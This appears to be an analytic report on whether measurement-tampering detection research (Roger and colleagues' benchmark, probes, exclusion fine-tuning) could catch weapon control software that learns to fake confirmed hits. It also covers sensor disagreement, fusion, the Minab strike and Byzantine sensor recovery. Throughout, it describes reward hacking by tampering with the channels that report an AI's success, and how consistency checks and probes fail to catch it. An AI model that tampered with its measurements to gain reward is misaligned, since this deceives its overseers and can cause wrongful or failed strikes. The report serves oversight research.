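Past strikes are another possible source of trusted examples. Roger and colleagues suggest collecting such examples while an AI system is still imitating human demonstrations, before reinforcement learning gives it a reason to tamper. Existing strike records are probably free of tampering by weapons, since no weapon in use is publicly known to learn from a score for confirmed hits. The records still contain honest mistakes and enemy deception, so someone would have to establish what each strike did.

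Troops who capture an area can do that by inspecting the sites. Their inspections could even provide known fakes, which the benchmark does without. Roger and colleagues kept all examples of tampering out of the trusted set, partly because identifying them would take an extra measurement, such as human judgment, that tampering might also fool. A soldier standing next to an intact launcher is much harder to fool. But inspections come late and cover a skewed sample of targets. An army can examine what it hit near a front line that later moved, but seldom what it hit deep in enemy territory or under a mountain.

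### Labels made from pictures

When nobody has inspected a site, people judge the damage from images. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* reports that DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system, verified more than 130,000 destroyed or damaged targets in two months of 2025. That is over 2,000 a day, too many for checkers to visit the sites. Such a record could serve as the untrusted set, which should be large and may contain errors, but it can't replace the trusted set.

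Research on natural disasters has the same weakness. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, identified 11 datasets for training automated damage assessment from the air. People had labeled all 11 from images alone, with no link to inspections on the ground. After Hurricane Laura hit Louisiana in 2020, people misjudged damage in drone images, and the authorities had repairable houses demolished as a result.

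A label read off the overhead image is another measurement, not ground truth, because the image is one of the channels in the feed. A detector trained on such labels learns to predict what the image will show. It would accept a decoy that looks destroyed from above, because the labelers would have accepted it too.

The labels are also inconsistent. Manzini and colleagues had 83 people label satellite images of buildings after three hurricanes. Reviewers rejected or edited 41 percent of the image tiles, and a committee then changed 24 percent of the individual labels. After this checking, the satellite labels still differed from drone labels for 29 percent of the buildings.

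Researchers define damage differently, which is part of the trouble. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) compares several sets of categories. The set used by Europe's emergency mapping service includes "possibly damaged", which may mean only that debris lies near the building or that its neighbor is damaged. Another research group suggests treating these buildings as intact. Applied to strikes, that rule would count every doubtful hit as a failure, while the opposite rule would count them all as successes. Either choice changes how many fake positives the data appear to contain, even if no weapon has tampered with anything.

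Some kinds of damage are rare in the data. In *Effective Damage Data Generation by Fusing Imagery with Human Knowledge*, a study with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Wei, Ardiles-Cruz and colleagues (2025) report that undamaged buildings outnumber those with minor damage by about eight to one in a leading set of disaster images. To add examples, they had Google's Gemini models generate pictures of damage. A classifier from their earlier work had an F1 score of 0.64 on 50 of these pictures and 0.67 on real ones, which they take as a sign that the generated pictures are realistic. F1 combines how many of the classifier's damage reports are correct with how much of the real damage it finds, and a perfect score is 1. They have not yet shown that training on the generated pictures improves a classifier. The label on a generated picture also comes only from the instruction that produced it,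 not from a real outcome.

Datasets from real wars can be very small. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (2026) uses 600 real image patches, of which 510 show bomb craters. The test set has only 22 patches without craters, so one false alarm changes the measured false-alarm rate by 4.5 percentage points. A program that labeled every patch as cratered would be right on 83 percent of the test set.

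### Measurements that the outcome causes

The techniques are meant to locate where the predictor computes whether success occurred. Roger and colleagues therefore wanted datasets in which a model would have to compute the true outcome to predict the measurements. Otherwise, the outcome might not appear anywhere in the model's calculations, in which case no probe could find it.

An image taken after a strike meets this condition fairly well, because the explosion causes the damage it shows. The seeker's last picture and a hit report sent before detonation don't meet it, because both precede the explosion. A model could predict both perfectly by working out the flight path, without computing what happened to the target.

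Suppose one in 20 warheads that reach the aim point fails to explode. The seeker's last picture looks the same either way, so an analyst who sees it should still put the chance of an explosion at 95 percent. Now suppose an overhead image shows damage after 90 percent of explosions and wrongly appears to show it after 10 percent of failures. An image with apparent damage would raise the chance of an explosion to 99.4 percent.

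Whether such a detector could be trained depends on which outcome it is meant to check. The seeker's picture and the hit report are good evidence that the weapon reached its aim point. But even the overhead image may do little to show that the target was the right one, because a building can look the same from above whatever people use it for. The strike on the school in Minab was a targeting mistake of this kind.

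A related assumption is that the measurements are sufficient when nobody tampers with them. Roger and colleagues state this in their follow-up post, and it lets them set honest mistakes aside. The assumption often doesn't hold for strike feeds. No image reliably shows what happened inside a bunker, so an overseer may have a full set of untampered, positive measurements and still be wrong. Roger and colleagues also expect that overseers could usually track only consequences that appear soon after an action, perhaps within a week. An enemy may take longer than that to repair or abandon a damaged headquarters.

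No technique beat the baselines on the function correctness dataset. Roger and colleagues suggest that the predictor may not represent whether the program is correct, and may only detect errors in the lines that a test uses. A predictor of strike images could take a similar shortcut by learning that a certain warhead leaves a certain crater at a certain aim point, and predicting the image without representing whether the target still works.

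### Predicting the measurements in a new place

A detector can only extract information that its predictor has computed. The clearest evidence comes from the diamond programs, where Roger and colleagues tested different models on the same task. With the smallest model, the AUROC for predicting measurements fell from about 0.95 to 0.87. All the detection techniques did worse on these weaker models, and the results varied widely depending on which actions were missing from the training data.

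For a strike, the predictor would take in the attack plan, earlier images of the target, and the weapon's readings and commands in flight. It would have to predict each channel's output, including an overhead image that nobody has taken yet. Damage assessment research mostly deals with the easier task of recognizing damage in an image taken after the strike.

Much of that research uses xBD, a public set of satellite images with labels for about 850,000 buildings in 19 disasters. According to Cioppa and colleagues, the model published with the dataset had an overall F1 score of 0.27, and the best later model they list reached 0.82. They add that xBD's documentation does not make clear whether the same regions appear in both the training and test data. If so, the scores overstate how well the models would work elsewhere.

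The loss was large in a test on a real explosion. *A Mamba-Based Multimodal Network for Multiscale Blast-Induced Rapid Structural Damage Assessment* (Ma, Selvakumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on xBD and applied to images of Beirut after the 2020 port explosion. The model still found the buildings, with an F1 score of 78.5 percent, but its score for classifying their damage was 1.39 percent.

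That number understates the model's performance because it is a harmonic mean of the results for three classes, so one very low result pulls it down. The model scored 81 percent on intact buildings, 28 percent on destroyed ones and 0.5 percent on damaged ones. Ma and colleagues note that xBD contains no explosions and uses different damage classes, which may account for much of the failure on damaged buildings. But 28 percent on destroyed buildings is far too low for confirming strikes.

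Further training on about 30 images from Beirut took roughly 13 minutes and raised the damage score to 84.8 percent and the score for destroyed buildings to 95 percent. The training and test images came from the same seven square kilometers around a single explosion, so the experiment doesn't show that the improved model would work in another city.

The loss can be smaller. Cioppa and colleagues describe tests on BRIGHT, another collection of images, covering 14 disasters around the world. The score was the overlap between the predicted and labeled areas as a share of their combined area, averaged over the classes. Models averaged about 50 percent with labeled examples from the test disaster and less than 40 percent without any. A detector's predictor might lose anywhere from a fifth of its accuracy to nearly all of it, depending on how much a new war differs from the training data.

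Retraining in each new theater would help, but it requires labels from that theater. At the start of a campaign, when commanders are striking the most unfamiliar targets, there are few labels, and most of them come from images.

Ma and colleagues raised the damage score further, to 88.3 percent, by giving the model a simulation of how strong the blast was at each point. Military planners could do the same, since they know the warhead and the aim point. But the model's output would then depend partly on the assumption that the weapon exploded where and how it should have. If the weapon failed, that assumption would bias the model towards reporting success, and the overhead image would no longer be an independent check.

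### Staging partial tampering

Probing for evidence of tampering was the most accurate technique on the diamond programs and the stories, but it needs cases in which the measurements contradict each other. The diamond dataset has about 3,000 of them. A weapon that has learned to tamper would produce few such cases, because contradictions lower its score. Roger and colleagues expect such a system to produce many real successes and many complete fakes, but very little in between.

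They propose two ways to get the missing examples. People could stage partial tampering, which is probably feasible even where they could not fool every measurement at once. Alternatively, developers could train a model with a weaker penalty for contradictions, so that it tampers carelessly. They would then have it generate many examples in a setting where tampering does little harm.

Both proposals could work for weapons. Testers on a range could record strikes in which one channel wrongly reports success while the others show that the target survived. Developers could use a simulator to reward a copy of the control software for reported hits and study what it does, without installing it in a weapon. The staged cases would reflect only the kinds of tampering that people thought of. The usefulness of the simulated cases would depend on how realistic the images were.

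The setting of the examples could also mislead the probe. If the trusted strikes come from a range and the contradictory ones from combat, the probe can separate the groups using the range's desert background. This may do limited damage, because the probe's task is to rank combat strikes against each other, and none of those has the range in the background. The technique also worked fairly well on stories, even though the trusted ones differed in style from the rest. Staging the tampering at the same sites as the trusted strikes would reduce the risk further.

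Contradictions with innocent causes are harder to deal with. Cloud, bad viewing angles and delays produce many of them in strike feeds, and the technique treats each one as a sign of tampering. Roger and colleagues tried to correct for this in the stories by leaving out a type of contradiction that can easily have an innocent cause. This made no significant difference, but contradictions in that dataset rarely had innocent causes.

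The method Daniels and colleagues propose may avoid the need for partial tampering. It trains two or more classifiers that all give the right answers on the trusted set. It then finds the unlabeled cases on which the classifiers disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there. Ideally, one classifier learns to recognize when the measurements indicate success, and another learns to recognize when success occurred. Inspecting a few strikes would be enough to tell which is which. Daniels and colleagues report competitive results on the tampering benchmark without using any measurements from the untrusted set.

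The method needs an estimate of how often the two ideas give different answers, or at least a lower limit on it. In tests on six image and text datasets, a version that assumed they differed in at least half of cases did poorly when the true share was smaller. A version that assumed a tenth was the best of the methods tested when that was the true share, but became less accurate as the share rose. Nobody knows what share of confirmed strikes are fake positives, and it would probably change during a war.

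### When the enemy tampers too

Roger and colleagues write that tampering by anyone other than the AI system is "not relevant in most scenarios". That is reasonable for a company that oversees its own software. But in a war, the enemy always has a reason to deceive the sensors, because success protects its soldiers and equipment.

Suppose the crew of an air defense radar sets out decoys and smoke, but a weapon finds the real radar and destroys it. In a second strike, the radar survives, but the weapon's control software has learned behavior that produces a good report whether or not the radar is destroyed. Every channel reports success in both strikes. A model that predicts the channels may also compute in both cases that they could easily have contradicted each other, since either the crew's decoys and smoke or the software's behavior might have fooled one sensor and not the rest. A probe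 that looks for this computation would give the two strikes similar scores.

An overseer can then make the alarm strict or lenient, and neither works well. A strict alarm rejects real hits where the enemy tries hardest to deceive, which is likely where it keeps the targets it values most, while a lenient alarm accepts hits that the weapon faked. If the scores were also used to train the software, a strict alarm would favor attacks on targets without decoys. Roger and colleagues point out that a detector able to distinguish an AI system's own tampering from other people's could help train the system to defend the sensors. Without that ability, the detector might cause the system to be penalized as much for defending the sensors as for attacking them.

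The benchmark tests only part of this problem. In the stories, outsiders try to make a successful AI look like a failure, but an enemy often wants a failed strike to look successful, since a radar that the attacker believes destroyed is safe from another strike. A weapon whose score depends on confirmed hits would gain from the same false report, so its tampering and the enemy's could reinforce each other without any contact between them. The diamond programs are closer to what an enemy does, because the robber can leave convincing substitutes for the diamond. But the predictor sees all of the robber's code, and a military can't count on knowing how the enemy plans to deceive it.

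The other hope behind the benchmark, that real and faked success make the measurements agree for different reasons, is less vulnerable to this problem. A detector built on it would check whether the destruction of the target explains the reports, regardless of who interfered. A real hit through smoke should pass, while a decoy or a false hit report should fail. But exclusion fine-tuning, which tries to use this difference, did poorly on the stories. Even its success on the diamond programs may have another cause. Roger and colleagues found that a simplified version, which left out a part of the training that should matter if the technique works by using this difference, had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 for the full technique.

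### How strike data meet the five needs

The ratings below assume that success means the strike destroyed the intended target.

| Need | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted set | Partly met | Test ranges and inspected sites supply known outcomes, but there are few of them and they differ from most combat strikes. |
| Measurements that the outcome causes | Partly met | Overhead images taken after the strike qualify. The seeker's last picture and a hit report sent before detonation do not. |
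| A model that predicts the measurements well | Unmet | Existing models mostly recognize damage in later images instead of predicting it, and they can lose most of their accuracy in a new place. |
| Examples of partial tampering | Unmet | No weapon is publicly known to have produced any. Testers could stage them, but honest contradictions would still be mixed in with the real cases. |
| A single tamperer | Unmet | The enemy also tries to deceive the sensors, and the most successful technique cannot separate its deception from the weapon's. |

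## How often do honest feeds disagree, and what does fusion do to the disagreement?

A consistency check treats disagreement between channels as a warning, which works only if honest channels rarely disagree. In damage assessment they disagree often, so most alarms may have nothing to do with tampering. Fusion, which combines several channels into one estimate or picture, can instead cause missed alarms by removing a disagreement before any check runs.

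### Why accurate channels disagree

Two channels can both be accurate and still conflict because they record different things. An overhead image shows a roof, but much of the damage may lie beneath it. After the Second World War, American survey teams inspected bombed sites and compared the damage with what photo interpreters had reported. Rauch (2002) writes in *Assessing Airpower's Effects*, an Air Force thesis, that the interpreters had missed damage at every type of target surveyed. At synthetic oil plants, they often missed broken water lines and electric cables, damage that was among the most harmful to production.

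Photographs taken during a raid had the opposite bias, because fires, smoke and collapsing buildings suggested more damage than the bombs had done. For the same raid, a picture from a bomber could overstate the damage and a reconnaissance picture from the next day could understate it.

Honest feeds can also disagree because they observe the target at different times. In Vietnam, reconnaissance aircraft flew over a target five to seven minutes after the strike, a compromise between staying close to the fighters that protected them and waiting for the smoke to clear. Once an aircraft had photographed an anti-aircraft missile site, the damage report typically took about 12 hours, but the enemy could move the site in four. An accurate report on the photograph could therefore contradict an equally accurate observation made later that day.

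Resolution also limits what interpreters can see. In the Second World War, the available photographs let them detect only catastrophic damage to aircraft on the ground. A pilot who reported seeing bullets strike a parked aircraft and an interpreter who reported the same aircraft intact could both be honest.

People also use the same words differently. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, complained about how his intelligence staff scored damage to bridges. In Sopko's version of the story, in *Combat Assessment*, the staff would call a four-span bridge 25 percent damaged if bombs had dropped one span, even though nothing could cross it. Rauch tells the story with two spans and 50 percent. Both percentages describe physical damage, but Schwarzkopf cared about function, and by that measure the bridge was completely out of action.

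The dispute over damage to Iraq's armored divisions in the same war arose partly because analysts used different sources. Rauch writes that national intelligence agencies relied only on their own satellites and other national systems, and that their estimates conflicted with those made in the field. Field staff also used pilots' reports, gun-camera film and the accounts of Iraqi deserters. Schwarzkopf later said that if he had waited to convince the CIA, "we'd still be in Saudi Arabia", although evidence on the ground later supported the CIA.

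Some disagreements between honest feeds are clerical. *Battle Damage Assessment* (Diehl and Sloan, 2005) describes a 2002 military exercise in South Korea in which the simulation and the participants' databases used different versions of the same message format, and mission reports piled up for 24 hours. During such a delay, one database can list a target as struck while another still lists it as untouched.

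### How often two views of a building conflict

The best recent measurement of honest disagreement comes from a study of natural disasters, *When Satellite and Street Views Disagree* (Yang and Zou, 2026). Yang and Zou paired overhead images with ground-level photographs of the same places after a wildfire and two hurricanes. They trained one model to rate damage from the overhead images and another to rate it from the ground-level photographs, both on a three-level scale. A conflict is any case where the two ratings differ.

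Yang and Zou also tested several ways of combining the views and compared them with an "oracle" that counts a conflict as solved if either model is right, as if someone always knew which view to believe. The accuracy figures below cover only the conflicts.

| | Eaton wildfire, 2025 | Hurricane Ian | Hurricane Milton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 1,984 | 300 | 254 |
| Share of pairs in conflict | 9.6% | 33.2% | 25.7% |
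| Accuracy of the better single view | 48.6% | 52.9% | 55.7% |
| Accuracy of the best fusion method | 76.8% | 62.4% | 64.9% |
| Accuracy of the oracle | 96.1% | 89.6% | 96.4% |
| Gap between best fusion and oracle | 19.3 points | 27.2 points | 31.5 points |

Fusion helped in all three disasters, but it was still wrong in about a quarter to more than a third of the conflicts. Yang and Zou conclude that current methods do not use most of the evidence specific to each view.

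The gap probably overstates what a better method could gain, because part of the oracle's score is luck that no real method could reproduce. With two damage levels, one of two conflicting models must be right, so the oracle would score 100 percent even if both were guessing. With three levels, one of two models guessing at random would still be right in two-thirds of their conflicts.

The conflict rates also depend on the models. Yang and Zou used small image classifiers, and better ones would probably conflict less. Some conflicts arise because trees hide a building or a photograph is matched to the wrong place. The Ian result is also weaker because 299 of the 300 test cases shared a sequence of street photographs with the training data. When Yang and Zou separated the two sets by area, every model did worse. Homes after a storm also differ from military targets after a strike, so the rates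 are only a rough guide to a strike feed.

The best method for the wildfire gave more weight to the ground photograph when its model was confident and the building was in the center of the frame. Inspectors had photographed particular buildings after the wildfire. The hurricane photographs were panoramas taken from the road that rarely showed a building prominently, and on these the method did no better than ordinary fusion. Cropping the panoramas toward the buildings raised the benefit of fusion on conflicts from 6.4 to 10.9 points for Ian and from 6.7 to 14.9 points for Milton, while random crops of the same size did not.

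Conflicts were also more common where the fire had done more damage, with a correlation of 0.615 between the share of conflicts and the average damage across 25 map tiles. Fire damage clusters, so 25 neighboring tiles are weaker evidence than 25 separate places would be. The correlation for Milton was not statistically significant. If strikes follow the wildfire pattern, a consistency check would raise most of its false alarms in areas that weapons had really damaged.

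Even with no tampering, the two models sometimes agreed on a wrong verdict. Yang and Zou's accuracy figures imply that when the models agreed, they matched the label about 98 percent of the time for the wildfire, but only about 79 percent for Hurricane Ian and 83 percent for Hurricane Milton.

### What honest conflicts do to an alarm

To see what such rates would mean for an overseer, suppose a military collects 10,000 strike confirmations, 10 of which involve tampering. A check catches 9 of those 10 but also flags 15 percent of the honest confirmations.

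Fifteen percent of the 9,990 honest confirmations is about 1,499 false alarms. Adding the 9 real cases gives 1,508 alarms, of which more than 99 percent are false. An analyst would investigate about 168 alarms for each case of tampering found. At the Iran campaign's 340 strikes a day, the 10,000 confirmations would take about a month. Analysts would face about 50 alarms a day and find a real case about every three days.

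The problem arises mostly because tampering is rare. Even if the check flagged only 1 percent of honest confirmations, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every 9 real ones. For half the alarms to be real, it could flag at most about one honest confirmation in 1,100.

A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same accuracy and examined only the 1,508 flagged cases, it would keep about 8 of the real ones and 225 of the false ones, raising the share of real cases from 0.6 to 3.5 percent. But if smoke over the target caused the first false alarm, it may well cause a second one. Two checks that both compare the seeker's picture with an overhead image would remove few of each other's mistakes.

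The tampering rate in this example is a guess, and no measured rate exists. The rate at which honest feeds disagree is easier to estimate, since it could be measured on a test range or at a set of inspected sites.

### Weighing channels by reliability

An overseer who sees many conflicts between channels may prefer to combine them and give the reliable ones more weight. *Trust-Aware Multimodal Data Fusion for Yield Estimation* (Patel, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2025) does this to estimate the yield of the 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut, meaning the amount of TNT that would release the same energy. It uses four kinds of evidence: earthquake sensors, the size of the crater, satellite radar images, and street photographs that an AI model had sorted by visible damage.

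The usual way to combine such evidence is to calculate how probable each set of observations would be for each possible yield, then multiply the probabilities. This assumes that the error estimates for a vague photograph are as reliable as those for a precise measurement. Patel and colleagues instead raised each probability to a power between 0 and 1, called a trust weight. A low weight makes a channel's probabilities differ less from one yield to another, so the channel has less influence on the result. The four weights sum to 1, and the method learns them from how well each channel fits the rest of the model.

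| Evidence | Trust weight | Likely yield from this evidence alone, in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Crater | 0.344 | 0.11–1.06 |
| Earthquake sensors | 0.281 | 0.16–0.71 |
| Street photographs | 0.221 | 0.03–1.97 |
| Satellite radar | 0.154 | 0.02–2.08 |
| All four combined | 1 | 0.11–1.00 |

The ranges are meant to contain the true yield with 95 percent probability. The most probable yield was similar for all four channels, between 0.26 and 0.34 kilotons. The combined range is wider than the one from the earthquake sensors alone because the weights add up to 1, so the four channels together count as only one full piece of evidence. Equal trust would give each channel a weight of 0.25. The ranking of the channels is uncertain because the plausible ranges for their weights overlap substantially.

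Even the most trusted channel contains a large disagreement. Patel and colleagues cite earlier satellite work that found a crater 140 meters across. Using coarser images, they measured an oval of 108 by 47 meters, which has the same area as a circle 71 meters across. In their formula, yield rises with the cube of the diameter, so a 71-meter crater implies 0.36 kilotons, while a 140-meter crater would imply 2.7, close to the theoretical maximum for all the ammonium nitrate in the warehouse. The table shows only one crater estimate, so a reader of the combined result would not learn that another image had supported a far higher yield.

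When Patel and colleagues corrupted a channel in simulations, it lost trust weight, and they suggest using low weights to identify problem data. But a weight measures how well a channel fits the model and the other evidence, not whether it is correct. If three channels shared an error, a correct fourth channel could be mistaken for the problem and lose influence.

### Averages and discarded readings

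Simpler fusion methods can hide a conflict completely. The earlier miss distances of 5, 20 and 20 meters, each with a standard error of 2 meters, have an average of 15 meters, which matches none of the channels' readings.

The usual formula gives that average a standard error of 2 divided by the square root of 3, or about 1.2 meters. The formula uses only the errors stated in advance, so readings of 19, 20 and 21 meters would produce the same standard error. An officer who sees "15 meters, plus or minus 1.2" cannot tell that one channel put the weapon close to the aim point and two put it far away. A residual test on the original readings would raise an alarm, but the disagreement can't be detected from the average alone.

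Discarding the reading that differs most gives a cleaner result. In this example it removes the 5 and leaves 20 meters, which is right if the first channel was faulty. But suppose the datalink message is a copy of the seeker's estimate, so both give 5 meters and only the overhead image gives 20. The same rule then removes the overhead image. The two remaining readings agree, and the fused report puts the weapon 5 meters from its aim point.

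People can remove disagreements in a similar way. Rauch reports that in Vietnam, American agencies often differed over the results of a strike and had to agree before Washington released the next set of targets. That gave commanders a reason to want a single answer quickly. A planner who saw only the agreed figure could not tell how much doubt there had been.

### One report that arrives twice

Double counting is harder to notice because every message may be accurate. A weapon might send a hit report to both the aircraft that launched it and an operations center. The crew then repeats the report in their mission report, which goes to the same center. If the software treats the two messages as separate evidence, it counts one observation twice.

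Suppose the hit report gives a miss distance of 5 meters and an overhead image gives 20, again with standard errors of 2 meters. If the software counts each reading once, the average is 12.5 meters with a standard error of 1.4. If it counts the hit report twice, the average falls to 10 meters and the software calculates a standard error of 1.2, but the true standard error rises to 1.5 because the second copy adds no information and gives one reading too much weight.

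The effect grows when reports circulate. If one center sends its estimate to another, which adds its own data and sends the result back, the first center may count its own observation again. If it counted the same reading ten times, the calculated standard error would be 0.6 meters instead of 2.

Copies also weaken the residual test. With one hit report and one overhead image, a test set to give one false alarm in a hundred would raise an alarm when the two differed by more than 7.3 meters. If the same report arrived ten times and the software counted eleven channels, the difference would have to exceed 10.1 meters. The alarm threshold allows for scatter among eleven separate channels, and the lack of scatter among the ten copies offsets much of their conflict with the image.

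This risk is realistic in military databases. Diehl and Sloan found damage information scattered across many unconnected systems, and their program built a single database that drew on three of them. Pooling lets people find the information, but the combined database also needs a way to identify entries that come from the same original report.

Patel and colleagues' own calculation includes a small case of the same problem. They treat the crater's length and width as independent observations, although both come from one outline drawn on one image. An outline drawn too far out on all sides would make both measurements too large.

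### Covariance intersection

If the software can't tell which reports share a source, it can use a method called covariance intersection, which Patel and colleagues credit to Julier and Uhlmann. The method combines two estimates without assuming anything about how their errors are related. For a single quantity, the rule is:

1 ÷ combined variance = w ÷ first variance + (1 − w) ÷ second variance

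Here w is a number between 0 and 1, usually chosen to minimize the combined variance. The combined estimate is an average of the readings, weighted in proportion to their terms on the right-hand side. Ordinary fusion omits the factors w and 1 − w, so it adds the two pieces of evidence in full.

For the readings of 5 and 20 meters, both with a variance of 4, covariance intersection with equal weights gives 12.5 meters with a variance of 4, or a standard error of 2 meters. Ordinary fusion would reduce the standard error to 1.4 meters. If the two errors are unrelated, 1.4 is correct and covariance intersection is too cautious. If the errors always move together, as they do when one report copies another, the true standard error is 2 meters. Positive correlations in between give values between 1.4 and 2 meters, and negative correlations give less than 1.4, so the true standard error never exceeds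 2 meters.

Covariance intersection therefore gains no precision from combining two equally precise readings of one distance. It is more useful when the channels are precise in different directions. Suppose one channel locates an impact to within 1 meter east to west but only 3 meters north to south, and another does the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a standard error of about 1.3 meters in both directions. Ordinary fusion would give 0.95 meters, which is too small if the errors are related.

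Patel and colleagues object that this caution significantly degrades performance when the estimates are highly correlated. In the example of the two distances, the opposite is true: the result is exact when one estimate is a copy of the other, and the method wastes the most information when their errors are unrelated. Their objection makes more sense if someone knows the correlation and could use it to improve the estimate. They also object that the method assumes errors follow a bell curve, an assumption that suits distances better than damage categories.

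Their own method is closely related to covariance intersection. Multiplying the weighted probabilities gives the same formula when errors follow a bell curve and the trust weights are fixed and add up to 1, but their method learns the weights from the data. In their simulations, its 95 percent ranges contained the true value about 95 percent of the time and were at least as narrow as those of the alternatives.

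Covariance intersection stops a repeated report from creating false confidence, but only if each channel's reported error is correct. It also doesn't show that the readings conflict, so an officer who receives "12.5 meters, plus or minus 2" can't tell that the two sources were 15 meters apart.

### The contradiction that did not reach the target list at Minab

Before the strike on the girls' school in Minab, American databases listed the compound as an Iranian military site, although images had shown a school there for years. That contradictory evidence never reached the people who prepared the attack. Press accounts attribute the error to stale data, not tampering.

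The fullest account comes from a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Torpey's (2026) summary of it in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, a 2018 commercial satellite image of the school shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

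One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the main database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated its record.

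The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, after the soccer pitch and playground markings appeared. If both dates are right, the imagery would already have shown the change, so its age can't explain the mistake.

It is unclear whether anyone compared that image with others before the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the normal procedure, in which people review each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours and can ask for software to compare older and newer images if they notice an anomaly. Military experts told Albergotti they did not know whether anyone had requested this for Minab. The weakness of this procedure is that a reviewer may need the comparison to notice the anomaly. Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more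 buildings than earlier reported* (2026) says that within days of the strike, NPR had reviewed commercial images of the site and suggested outdated targeting information as a possible cause.

Accounts differ on the role of AI. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Officials in Torpey's account also blamed bad intelligence, but said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. The accounts are compatible, because people could have created the error and then trusted software to catch it.

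Palantir disputes that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data.

Maven is appealing because it replaces several separate systems. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders would otherwise have to consult eight or nine. Someone who moves between systems might notice that two of them disagree. With a single display, the user sees a disagreement only if the software shows it, and the software can't show a note stored in a system it isn't connected to.

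The law requires an attacker to do more than trust a display. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. According to Torpey, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do so, and that the failure went beyond negligence.

After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. Torpey does not report how often they flag valid targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. At the 15 percent rate in the invented example, checking all of them would have produced about 150 alarms. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one by then.

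## What happens when the weapon controls or influences most of the channels?

Comparing channels detects tampering best when most of them have not been tampered with. A weapon with a seeker and a datalink produces two of the three main channels in its own confirmation feed. If its software learned to tamper with them, untampered channels could be in the minority. Nobody has published a study of this situation for weapons. The closest research covers sensor attacks on aircraft, power grids and other computer-controlled systems, and most of it is mathematical or simulated.

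An overseer needs less untampered evidence to detect that something is wrong than to identify which channel is wrong or to recover the truth. Even when an alarm is correct, it can lead the overseer to blame an untampered channel.

### When the honest channel is the outlier

In the earlier example, three channels each estimate how far a weapon landed from its aim point. Each has a standard error of 2 meters, and the residual test raises an alarm when its statistic, T, exceeds 9.21. Suppose the true distance is 20 meters and every altered channel reads 5 meters.

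| Channels altered | Readings (meters) | T | Alarm? | Distance after discarding the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5, 20, 20 | 37.5 | Yes | 20 meters (correct) |
| Two | 5, 5, 20 | 37.5 | Yes | 5 meters (wrong) |
| Three | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | No | No outlier; all read 5 meters (wrong) |
| Two, with a coarse honest channel | 5, 5, 20 | 1.0 | No | 5 meters (wrong) |

T depends only on how far apart the readings are, so it is the same whether the weapon altered one channel or two. The alarm shows that at least one channel is wrong, but not whether the weapon landed 5 or 20 meters from its aim point. Discarding the outlier leaves two correct readings if the weapon altered one channel, but if it altered two, this removes the only correct reading and leaves two false ones that agree perfectly.

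When all three channels are altered, T is zero. Three unaltered channels would give a T below 0.02 only about once in a hundred strikes, but an overseer would need to know which channels are copies before treating such close agreement as suspicious.

The last row of the table changes only the precision of the honest channel, from a standard error of 2 meters to one of 15. When the two altered channels agree, the formula for T reduces to:

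T = (honest reading − altered reading)² ÷ (honest channel's error variance + 2)

The difference is 15 meters in both cases. A precise honest channel gives 225 ÷ 6, or 37.5, while a coarse one gives 225 ÷ 227, or about 1. Untampered channels would give a result at least as large as the coarse channel's 61 percent of the time. A 15-meter difference no longer triggers the alarm once the honest channel's standard error exceeds about 4.7 meters. If that standard error is 15 meters, the honest reading must differ from the other two by about 46 meters to trigger the alarm.

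Fusion makes the problem worse because it gives more weight to precise channels. The fused estimate would be a distance of 5.1 meters, plus or minus 1.4. An untampered overhead image could have almost no effect on the verdict if smoke or a poor viewing angle made it less precise.

### How many channels recovery needs

Let q be the number of corrupted sensors, which may report anything. The facts to be estimated are called the state, and the state is observable from a group of sensors if their honest readings would be enough to determine it. Without measurement noise, an overseer can always recover the state if and only if it remains observable after any 2q sensors are removed. Recovery therefore needs more than 2q sensors in total. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (Ren, Mo and colleagues, 2019) uses this condition for quantities that stay constant, such as a miss distance.

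If up to q sensors may be corrupted, 2q sensors are too few to guarantee finding the true value. Suppose four channels measure the miss distance directly, up to two may be corrupted, and the readings are 5, 5, 20 and 20. The distance could be 20, with the first two channels false, or 5, with the last two false. Both explanations require two corrupted channels, so the readings can't be used to determine which is correct. With a fifth channel, at least three uncorrupted channels would show the true distance, and a false value could appear on at most two.

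*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) extends the argument to sensors that measure different things. It borrows from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a message after some of its symbols have changed. If any two possible states would produce different readings on at least d sensors, an overseer can detect up to d − 1 corrupted sensors, because making one state look exactly like another requires corrupting at least d. The overseer can correct the readings only if fewer than d ÷ 2 sensors are corrupted. With d ÷ 2 or more, the readings may match a false state as well as the true one.

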